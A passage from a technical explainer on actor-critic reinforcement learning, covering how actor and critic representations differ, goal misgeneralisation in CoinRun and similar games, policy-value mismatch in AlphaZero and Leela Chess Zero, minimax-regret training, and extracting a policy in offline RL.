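| PPO | value, in a network shared with the critic | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | value, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | advantage, with step order removed | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Overall, PPG did best on training levels and the advantage-based methods did best on unseen ones. The clearest case is Climber, where PPG and IDAAC both scored 10.2 on training levels, but on unseen levels PPG fell to 2.8 and IDAAC only to 8.3. PPG did better on unseen levels of StarPilot, scoring 47.2 against IDAAC's 37.0. In Ninja, the game in the level-length example, the two scored almost the same, at 6.6 and 6.8. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is well within the variation between runs.

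Two further variants did worse than DAAC on unseen levels. One kept the separate critic but had the actor's network predict values again. The other kept a single network and added an advantage head alongside the value head. These results suggest that the harm comes from fitting values with the actor's own weights. Raileanu and Fergus concede that they have no firm theoretical argument for why advantages work better.

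They also changed the backgrounds of 1,000 stored screens and measured how much each network's outputs moved. The advantage predictions of DAAC and IDAAC moved less than the value predictions of PPO and PPG, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods. Some Procgen actions have identical effects, which makes the comparison of action probabilities hard to interpret. Even so, an unstable value estimate is not enough to infer that the policy was equally unstable.

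### What the features contain

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measured what information the actor and the critic extract from the screen. It used mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the features of a PPO agent on Procgen changed when the actor and the critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

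| What the features reveal | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward lies ahead | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens followed one another | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's features contained more information about the particular level and how it unfolds, while the actor's contained more about actions. The same specialisation appeared in PPG and a close variant of it. A separate pair of networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

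One compact set of features may not suit both the actor and the critic. In a hypothetical factory job, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It gets a larger reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the job early. The best actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective. The best critic needs to know how many parts are left, because an agent that always decides correctly gets the same reward for each part. The critic's features could therefore be identical for a good part and a defective one when the same number of parts remain. An actor with only those features could not tell the two apart, so its best policy would be to reject every part to keep the job going.

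Garcin and colleagues also give a bound on how much performance can drop outside the training levels:

$$\text{drop in return} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D is twice the largest possible value, and the last term is the information the actor's features carry about which level it is in. If the largest value is 10 and there are 200 levels, features that identify the level completely carry 5.3 units of information, and the drop can be at most 4.6. If the features carry one unit, the drop can be at most 2. The bound limits the drop but does not predict its actual size. Still, it gives a reason to keep level-specific information out of the actor.

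Surprisingly, the table shows that the actor's features carried 37% more information about value, although the actor no longer shared a network with the critic and was not trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues traced most of the increase to the data. The critic's feedback steered the actor towards situations whose screens held more information about value, and the actor's network extracted about the same fraction of it as before. So even with separate networks, the critic influences what the actor learns by affecting which situations the actor visits. When the researchers gave the critic extra training objectives, this influence usually made performance worse.

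Their results also help to explain why PPG works even though it trains the actor's network to predict values. That training improved performance only with large, varied batches, from which the network tends to learn facts about value that hold across levels. These measurements all describe features. Garcin and colleagues did not compare the actions that the actor favoured with those that the critic scored highest, so the difference in features is only a possible cause of disagreement.

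### How far one update spreads

The actor and the critic may also differ in how much an update on one situation changes their outputs in others. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) measured this by updating a network on one situation and recording how its outputs changed across a whole set. Repeating this for each situation in the set fills a square grid. A lookup table changes only the entry it updates, so its grid is zero everywhere except the diagonal, and the grid's rank (the number of independent patterns in it) is as high as possible. A network with a single adjustable weight changes all its outputs at once, so its grid has rank one. A higher rank therefore indicates more memorising and less generalising.

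On Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank of agents that learn only Q values started low and rose sharply over the first several million frames. Their networks ended up generalising less between situations than networks with random weights. Agents trained without any reward kept a low rank. On Procgen, with ten training levels per game, the separate critic in DAAC had the highest rank early in training in every game, and often kept it throughout. The actors started with the lowest rank, though in some games they later overtook the critic.

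Lyle and colleagues attribute the critic's tendency to memorise to its training targets, which include its own estimates for later situations. For a table, they worked out how fast each pattern of error shrinks:

$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\;\text{error}_i(0)$$

The number λ is 1 for an error that is the same everywhere, and near 0 or negative for an error that changes abruptly from one situation to the next. With a discount rate of 0.99, a uniform error still has 95% of its size at t = 5, while an abrupt one (λ = 0) has less than 1%. This is because the critic error from the first section depends on both the current and next estimates. If every estimate is 10 too low, the two mistakes nearly cancel and the critic error increases by only 0.1. If only the current estimate is 10 too low, it increases by the full 10. Early in training, the critic therefore fits sharp local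 differences before it learns the broad shape of the values, which can leave the network with weights that behave like a lookup table. Training on complete returns would shrink every pattern of error at the same rate.

One attempted remedy was to train fresh networks to copy the action probabilities of finished PPO agents, using only situations those agents had met. In several games, including Climber and BigFish, the copies scored clearly higher than the originals on unseen levels. The copies learned from the actor's outputs and not from value targets, so this result fits the idea that value training had damaged generalisation. However, they also learned from a teacher that had stopped changing, which may account for some of the gain.

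Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes a related problem that she calls capacity loss, in which networks become worse at fitting new targets as training goes on. Capacity loss would add to the effect of the accumulated feedback described in the previous section, making a policy even slower to correct old preferences.

### A critic with a label for each level

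Raileanu and Fergus treat memorising levels as a risk for the actor. Liu and colleagues show experimentally that it can help the critic, as long as the actor does not memorise the levels too. Their gain on Procgen, reported in the previous section, came from giving the critic the identity of the current level, and their smaller experiments show why this helps.

In one experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a cart under two strengths of gravity, 10 and 50. After 0.3 seconds, the same push from the same starting position left the pole at 38 degrees under the weaker gravity and at 51 degrees under the stronger. Much like the two Ninja levels, the two cases look identical at the start but have different values. A critic without a gravity label settled on an estimate between the two values, which made the feedback under strong gravity too negative. A critic with one head per gravity did badly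 at first because the head for the harder case had to learn from scratch, but its agent later balanced the pole much more reliably.

Liu and colleagues also tested other explanations. When both labels stood for the same gravity, the label made no difference. When all the data went through one of the two heads, the gain disappeared, so it didn't come from having extra heads. A single learned correction for each gravity recovered only part of the gain, which suggests that the right correction varies by position.

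The same pattern appeared with a simulated two-legged walker, which trained on 100 terrains, 90 of them difficult, and was then tested on 100 new ones. Its average return on the new terrains was 90.7 with a critic without the label, and 155.6 or 190.4 with a critic that had it, depending on the design. Making the critic without the label five times larger did not close the gap. Giving the label to the actor as well made performance collapse on both the training terrains and the new ones.

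A critic built this way has no head for a level outside its training set. Liu and colleagues discard the critic after training, so they don't need one. But without one, the critic has no single score for an action in an unseen level, since its 200 heads may give 200 different scores. To check whether the actor and critic disagree there, a researcher would first have to train a new head on that level, and the result would reflect the new training as well as the old.

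### What a shared network passes on

Even when the actor and the critic share a network, they can respond differently to an unfamiliar situation, because the shared features feed two separate heads. A change in a feature affects each output according to that head's own weights.

Suppose the actor and critic share a feature that responds to black backgrounds and currently has the value 1. The critic's head multiplies it by 4. In the actor's head, the preference for going right over standing still has a weight of −1 on this feature, left over from a coincidence in the training levels. That preference is 0.5 in total, so the actor goes right 62% of the time. The critic then underestimates the value of a level with a black background, and its update raises the feature to 1.5. The critic's estimate rises by 2, as intended, but the actor's preference for going right falls to 0, and its chance of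 going right drops to 50%. As a side effect, the critic's correction has made the actor less likely to make the move that leads to the reward, without any feedback about going right.

In several Procgen games, Lyle and colleagues found that an actor sharing a network with its critic behaved more like a lookup table early in training than a separate actor did. Cobbe and colleagues tested a single-network version of PPG in which the critic's updates could not alter the shared layers while the actor was learning. It performed almost as well as the version with two networks. The harm therefore comes mostly from letting the critic's errors change the shared features while the actor depends on them, rather than from sharing itself.

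No term in the combined objective compares the action probabilities with the value estimates. A shared network can fit both on its training levels and still disagree with itself in a new level, where the critic's value estimate falls as the actor moves the agent right.

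## Have game-playing agents acted against their own critics?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in CoinRun, another of the Procgen games. The agent kept moving right while its critic's estimate fell. Researchers have also found mismatches between policy and critic in programs that play board games, and in some cases the policy was correct and the critic was wrong.

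### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The actor and the critic were two heads on one shared network.

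They then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. It missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it wasn't completely indifferent to it. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training.

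To find out what the critic had learned, they compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. The maps are hard to interpret, though, because even a buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the estimate.

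The coin and the end wall always appeared together in training, so the critic could predict the reward just as well from the wall and did not need to track the coin. Once the critic's estimates were accurate, the coin also gave the actor almost no feedback. The estimate just before the agent touches the coin is close to 10, so the critic error when the reward of 10 arrives is about 10 − 10 = 0.

The higher estimates near the end probably reflect lower danger more than shorter delay. The discount rate was 0.999, so a coin the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth 9.05, and that delay alone lowers the estimate by less than 10%. An agent near the end has fewer enemies and obstacles left to get past, so it is more likely to reach the coin.

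### Walking through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, and was lower on the far side.

They concluded that the actor had learned to "move right" and the critic had learned to score "reach the wall" highest. They argued that an actor that generalised in line with this critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the actor learned what they call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because moving right was an unreliable stand-in for reaching the wall, which was itself an unreliable stand-in for reaching the coin.

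Checking whether the actor disagrees with a V critic requires the critic's estimate for each place the agent could move to. If the estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it, the critic error is 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, for stepping through and 0.999 × 9 − 9, or about −0.01, for standing still. The actor favours stepping through, which has the much worse error, so the actor and critic disagree. More training in these levels would at first push the actor towards staying at the wall.

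V predicts the reward the current policy will go on to collect. In training, the agent collected the coin as soon as it reached the wall, so the high estimate there is a forecast of the coin and doesn't show that the critic had a goal of reaching the wall. An agent that stayed at the wall because the estimate was high would earn nothing, and the critic would correct the estimate very slowly. If the critic is a table with a step size of 0.1, each step spent at the wall lowers the estimate by 0.01%, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps.

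The estimates beyond the wall are hard to interpret too. Training levels stopped at the wall, so neither head had received any feedback about the far side. The lower estimate might just be the network's output for an odd-looking screen. It might even be the more accurate one, because if there is no coin ahead, both places are worth 0 and the lower estimate is closer to that. For the actor, moving right led to the coin at the end of every training level, and no level gave feedback in favour of stopping there. When the actor carries on through a wall that no longer blocks the way, it extends the behaviour that the critic's feedback reinforced throughout training.

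A more decisive experiment would train the agent on levels with walls in the middle as well as at the end, some of them passable, so that both the policy and the critic get feedback about what lies behind a wall. The experimenters would save the game when the agent reaches a wall, then make it step right, stand still or turn back. After each choice they would record the critic's estimate and the reward the policy went on to collect. That would show whether the policy departs from its critic and which of the two is wrong. They would also need several separately trained agents, since the 114 cases are episodes, not agents, and several successive versions of each critic to rule out churn.

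One could test whether the critic's scores amount to a rival goal by freezing the critic and training a new actor in levels with passable walls, using the critic's errors as the only feedback. If the new actor learned to stop at the wall while the original actor went through, that would be much stronger evidence for Langosco and colleagues' reading than the original episodes are.

They also suggest that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even when the critic has learned the true values. Their experiment can't test this, because their critic ignored the coin as well. To support the suggestion, an agent would have to run past a coin that its own critic scores highly.

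### AlphaZero on games with known answers

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained versions of it on tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, and Connect Four. In all three games, the result of every position under perfect play is known, so the researchers could check the program's estimates against it.

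AlphaZero's network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Before each move, the program searches by simulating lines of play, 25 of them in the tic-tac-toe games and 50 in Connect Four. At each point in a line, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value-head estimate for the positions the search has found behind that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried:

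$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

P is the policy head's probability, N is the number of visits so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 16 visits, 12 of them to a move with a probability of 0.6 and a Q of 0.1. That move's total is its Q of 0.1 plus a bonus of 0.37, or 0.47. A move with a probability of 0.1 and no visits has a total of 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, so the search tries it next. If the positions that follow it score well, its Q rises and it gets more visits.

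The program chooses its move according to the visit counts. Training then adjusts the policy head to match those counts and the value head to match the game's result. As in PPO, no term in the training objective compares the two heads.

AlphaZero's value head has more influence than the critic does in CoinRun, because AlphaZero still uses it to choose every move after training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that replacing the value head with a random function makes the program play almost at random, but having the policy head give every move the same probability weakens it only somewhat.

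In ordinary tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues found that the program soon played optimally against a perfect opponent. They then measured the value head's squared error on every legal position. For a won position, the error exceeds 1 only if the value head gives a negative score, and exceeds 3.5 only if the score is below about −0.87. Errors above each threshold were noticeably common, and errors were largest in positions that the training games had rarely or never reached. In some of these positions, the program picked a winning move while its value head predicted a loss.

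Search can hide such a mistake because it averages estimates for later positions, which may be more accurate, instead of depending on the estimate for the current position. When a simulated line reaches the end of the game, the result comes from the rules of the game and not from an estimate.

### How much of the divergence is a matter of scale?

To measure the mismatch, Grupen and colleagues turned the value head into a policy of its own. They took its estimate for the position after each legal move and applied soft-max:

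$$\pi_v(a|s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's policy and the value-based policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the program puts more weight on moves that the value-based policy makes unlikely. The program's policy is based on visit counts, which already depend on the value head's estimates for later positions, so the divergence compares a one-move search using only the value head with a search many moves deep using both heads.

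For the two larger games, they looked for positions that the program was likely to evaluate badly. They had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself while forcing it to take the move its search rated least likely, which led it into positions it had probably overlooked in training. They kept the endgame positions where the value head's squared error exceeded 1.

Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program chooses some moves from the value-based policy instead of the search's visit counts. It also trains on a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each position, choosing the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's. The table gives averages over the positions they found, first for the ordinary program and then for the modified one.

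| Game | Positions | Value error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 → 1.20 | 1.41 → 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 → 1.29 | 0.975 → 0.425 |

The improvement in value error is probably smaller than it looks. Grupen and colleagues chose the positions because ordinary AlphaZero got them wrong, so almost any separately trained network would tend to do better on them. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe they reduced this problem by keeping only positions that three separately trained programs all got wrong. The modified program's average errors are also still above 1, the threshold used to choose the positions. The test on every legal tic-tac-toe position avoids the selection problem, and in that test the share of errors above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%.

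The divergence's scale makes it harder to interpret. Value estimates lie between −1 and 1, so the value-based policy can make one move at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as another. The search has no such limit and can put every visit on one move. The next table shows the divergence in that case for different value-head scores of the chosen move and the others.

| Legal moves | Chosen move 1, others −1 | All moves equal | Chosen move −1, others 1 |
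|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 3.14 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 1.95 | 3.81 |

With four legal moves, a value head that agrees perfectly with the search still has a divergence of 0.34, about the same as the modified program's average in 4×4 tic-tac-toe. A value head that scores all the moves equally gets 1.39, close to the ordinary program's average of 1.41, and one that ranks them backwards gets 3.14. The averages cover positions with different numbers of moves, so they can't identify which case was typical, but 1.41 is what one would expect from a value head that mostly failed to tell moves apart. Equal scores can also be correct. If all four moves win and the search has settled on one of them, an accurate value head also gets 1.39.

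Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero that started its games from random positions, so that it met every tic-tac-toe position many times. It made almost no large value errors, yet the divergence between its policy and its values was roughly a quarter higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They conclude that accurate values don't guarantee consistency with the policy. A simpler possibility is that accurate values also score worse on this measure whenever the search is more decisive than the soft-max can be.

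The remedy may work partly by adding exploration. When one of four moves wins, their soft-max picks it only 71% of the time, even with a perfect value head. Training games that mix in such choices reach more unusual positions, where the value head had been weakest. A cleaner measure of agreement would ignore scale and check whether the program's favoured move leads to the position with the highest estimate.

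### Chess moves that the value head ranks higher

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) made almost exactly that comparison in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero, and mostly examined its policy head without search. They gave the network chess puzzles with one clearly winning move and fed the output of each of its 15 layers through the policy head. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

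In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the policy head prefers. The soft-max scale can't produce this result, because the comparison depends only on which estimate is higher. However, the value head has an advantage, because it evaluates the positions after the moves, while the policy head works from the position before them.

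At the puzzle position itself, the policy and value heads agree. Sandmann and colleagues compared the value head's direct estimate with the average of its estimates for all the next positions, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. If the value function were accurate, the two numbers would be equal.

| Average chance of winning | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
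| Weighted average over the next positions | 23.0% | 70.4% |
| Estimate after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The low estimate for a forgotten puzzle is therefore a fairly accurate prediction of what this policy would achieve, even though the position is winning. The policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and that move accounts for more than half of the policy's 23.0% average chance of winning. Most of the remaining probability goes to moves that draw or lose. By the value head's scores, the correct move's chance of winning is more than 50 percentage points above that average, a very large advantage. This is a much clearer case than CoinRun of a policy favouring an action that its critic scores lower.

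The policy head would have received strong feedback towards the solutions if these puzzle positions had come up in training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each puzzle, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They think the positions most likely never came up, and that the network applied a preference for safe play that suits ordinary games. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice of material, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move.

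To test this, they adjusted the network's internal activity at a late layer so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the adjustment. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so safe play isn't the whole explanation, and reducing it sometimes hurts performance. They ran these causal tests on only one network.

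The 97.0% is a rate for selected positions, not for chess in general. The researchers chose positions where the policy had failed and where the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line. Both conditions make a high estimate after the correct first move more likely. The full engine finds these solutions with enough search, but it needs more search than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer. The last layer helps on puzzles that the network already solves.

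Search doesn't always repair a mismatch. In AlphaZero, errors in either head affect the search, which sets the policy head's targets for the next round of training. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero with exact solutions in games where the outcome depends on sparse features of the whole board, and describes how such errors weaken the self-improvement that the method depends on. In one of these games, Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. AlphaZero failed on rectangular boards, and giving the network several past positions as input did not fix this.

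Making the two heads identical does not solve the problem either. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in 9×9 Go, a network with a single output for both the policy (its preferences between moves) and the action values (its predictions of results) was far less effective than one with two separate heads.

### Wrong goals with no record of the critic

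Most evidence of goal misgeneralisation doesn't include the critic's scores. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as failing this way if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under a model of an agent pursuing some reward than under a model of a fixed, unoptimised rule. On a small grid, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. Neither condition involves the critic, so an agent can meet both while agreeing with its critic completely.

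"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to a reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A critic trained on the same levels would probably also score a new key highly, in which case the actor and critic agree and are both wrong. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but this doesn't show whether its critic favoured yellow objects, lines, or neither.

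Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 PPO agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first. With a single score for each object, they could correctly predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

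After the second stage of training, the agents still preferred features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them, as one would expect of an actor that keeps the sum of its past feedback. In these pipelines the first object never appeared in the second stage, so the agent received no direct feedback against it. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents valued the new goal's other feature much less than they would have otherwise, so training in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history by simulating a few numbers that change in the direction of higher reward. Their preference scores measure only behaviour, though, so they can't show whether the critic had kept or forgotten its old estimates for the first goal.

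### Training on levels that separate the goal from the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to include some training levels where the shortcut fails. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more random levels reduced it further. The critic's feedback can explain why a few such levels help. When an agent runs past the coin, it reaches the end and collects nothing, so the critic lowers its estimate for an end wall without a coin. Running past a coin then produces negative errors, while turning towards it doesn't.

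Separating the goal from the shortcut in 2% of levels doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation in every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents in three grid games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. One was a maze in which the cheese nearly always lay in the top left corner. In that maze and in a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of levels separated the goal from the shortcut. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent it.

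"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" proves that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal when the levels that would correct it are rare. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may settle on it. In new levels where the cheese is usually elsewhere, the same policy can lose most of the reward.

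Their alternative is to train against regret, which is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best policy would:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible choices of levels. A policy that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret in any level where the cheese is far from the corner, however rare such levels are in ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return under any mix of those levels. The proof assumes that the reward function is right even in the unusual levels and that the adversary can find them.

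In practice, an algorithm estimates the agent's regret on many levels and keeps returning to those with the highest estimates. A more advanced version also creates new levels by making small edits to these. In the cheese maze, every method of this kind avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1% of levels separated the cheese from the corner. When the level-editing method calculated regret exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

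Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return for each level, which designers usually don't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate that subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has ever earned there. In Keys and Chests, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely earns high returns by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there is too low and the method selects the wrong levels. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure called Maximised Negative Advantage in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. It identified difficult levels better than earlier estimates, but they designed it to help agents cope with larger and harder environments, not to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

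Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a critic's predictions to improve the regret estimate. A critic like the one in CoinRun would be a poor guide by itself, because its score was about the same whether or not a coin was in view. Comparing its predictions with the reward the agent receives would work better, because in a level where the coin has been moved, the critic's estimate is near 10 when the agent reaches the end wall, but the agent then collects nothing.

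## What happens when the critic is consulted at the moment of action?

In the earlier example, the robot takes the corridor more than 999 times in 1,000, although a Q critic that also learns from another robot's trips scores the shortcut at about 9.5 and the corridor at 0. If the robot compared the two scores before each trip and took the higher-scoring route, it would collect the ten cans straight away, with no change to the actor. To study actor-critic disagreement in the same way, an experimenter can freeze the actor and the critic, let the critic's scores influence the choice of action, and measure the reward. If the reward rises, the scores contained information that the actor was not using.

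A result of no improvement is harder to interpret. The actor and critic may already agree, the critic may be wrong, or the experiment may never have let the scores affect which action was taken. A common procedure draws several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest score. The robot draws the shortcut about once in 1,100 tries, so 16 draws have only a 1.4% chance of including it. The procedure would show almost no improvement, even though the disagreement between actor and critic is very large.

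A Q score assumes that the robot goes back to following the actor after one action, so the scores become out of date once the robot consults the critic at every step and takes the highest-scoring action. Sutton and Barto's textbook proves that always taking the highest-scoring action still can't do worse than following the actor, provided the scores are accurate for the actor.

### Where offline learning loses performance

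Much of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour. Offline methods use a value function to help tell good recorded actions from bad ones, yet they often do worse than simply imitating good data. Researchers had mostly blamed inaccurate value functions. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) considers two other explanations: that training fails to turn an accurate value function into a good policy, and that the policy acts badly in situations the dataset doesn't cover.

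To separate these explanations, they used methods that finish training the critic before training the actor, so they could vary the amount of data for each independently and record the results in a grid. If performance improves only when one of the two gets more data, that one is the limit. The grids cover 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments, including a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen.

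The method of policy extraction, which turns the critic's scores into a policy, often affected performance more than the method of training the critic. The main exception was a version of the maze with long routes and rare rewards, where the values were hard to learn.

### Three ways to turn scores into a policy

Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage:

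$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

D is the dataset, and a larger α gives the critic more influence. The critic-gradient method instead raises the score of the policy's own average action, μ(s), while a second term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,\mu(s))+\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

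Here a larger α means more imitation. Best-of-N sampling trains a policy only to imitate the dataset, then draws N actions from it at each step and takes the one that the critic scores highest:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the action is a robot's speed and the only recorded speed is 1. The critic's score rises by 2 for each unit of speed. If the policy's spread is fixed at 1, the critic-gradient method sets the average speed to 1 + 2/α, which is 3 when α is 1 and 1.2 when α is 10. Weighted imitation learns a speed of 1 for any α. Best-of-N sampling takes the fastest of N speeds scattered around 1.

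The table gives scores for five of the environments, averaged over the whole grid. The critic was trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the values of the better recorded actions without evaluating any action outside the dataset.

| Environment | Weighted imitation | Critic gradient | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah | 71 | 101 | 77 |
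| Kitchen robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Maze with a single goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm working from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The critic-gradient method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings (eight environments with two kinds of critic each). Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Park and colleagues tuned α or N separately for every cell of every grid. They tested only continuous actions, such as forces and speeds. When there are only a few possible actions, a program can score them all.

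They argue that weighted imitation makes poor use of the critic, partly because it can only blend recorded actions and can't move beyond them, even when the critic scores actions further out more highly. Its weights are also very uneven. At α = 1, an action with an advantage of 10 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with an advantage of 2, so the policy learns from a small part of the data and overfits it.

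The weights are also always positive, which can make an actor favour an action that its critic scores below average. Suppose a low-battery situation appears in the dataset only once, and the robot searched, with an advantage of −1. At α = 1, that record gets a weight of 0.37. Because the dataset contains no other action for that situation, a flexible enough network learns to search there every time. The ordinary actor update described earlier would have lowered the preference for searching.

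### Correcting the actor during use

To find out where trained policies still go wrong, Park and colleagues measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's in the training situations, in held-out situations from the same dataset, and in the situations the policies reached when they acted. They then let the agents continue learning by trial and error on six tasks. In many of the tasks, only the distance in the situations the policies reached shrank, and it was also the best predictor of performance. This suggests that the policies had already learned about as much as they could from the dataset, and that their remaining mistakes came in situations it didn't cover. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because a policy may find a good action that differs from the expert's.

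They propose two ways to use the critic in those situations. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the action the policy has chosen and moves it in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

If the critic scores a speed *a* as −(a − 3)², the best speed is 3. At a speed of 2 the gradient is 2, and the adjustment adds β times the gradient to the speed. A β of 0.1 therefore moves the speed to 2.2. A β of 1 moves it to 4, which is as far from the best speed as 2 was, and any larger β makes the speed worse than the original. Park and colleagues set β separately for each environment, from 0.0003 for the kitchen arm to 1 for the walker and cheetah.

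Test-time training (TTT) changes the actor's weights instead of its individual actions. It keeps training the actor on a mixture of the dataset and the situations the actor now meets, with the critic frozen:

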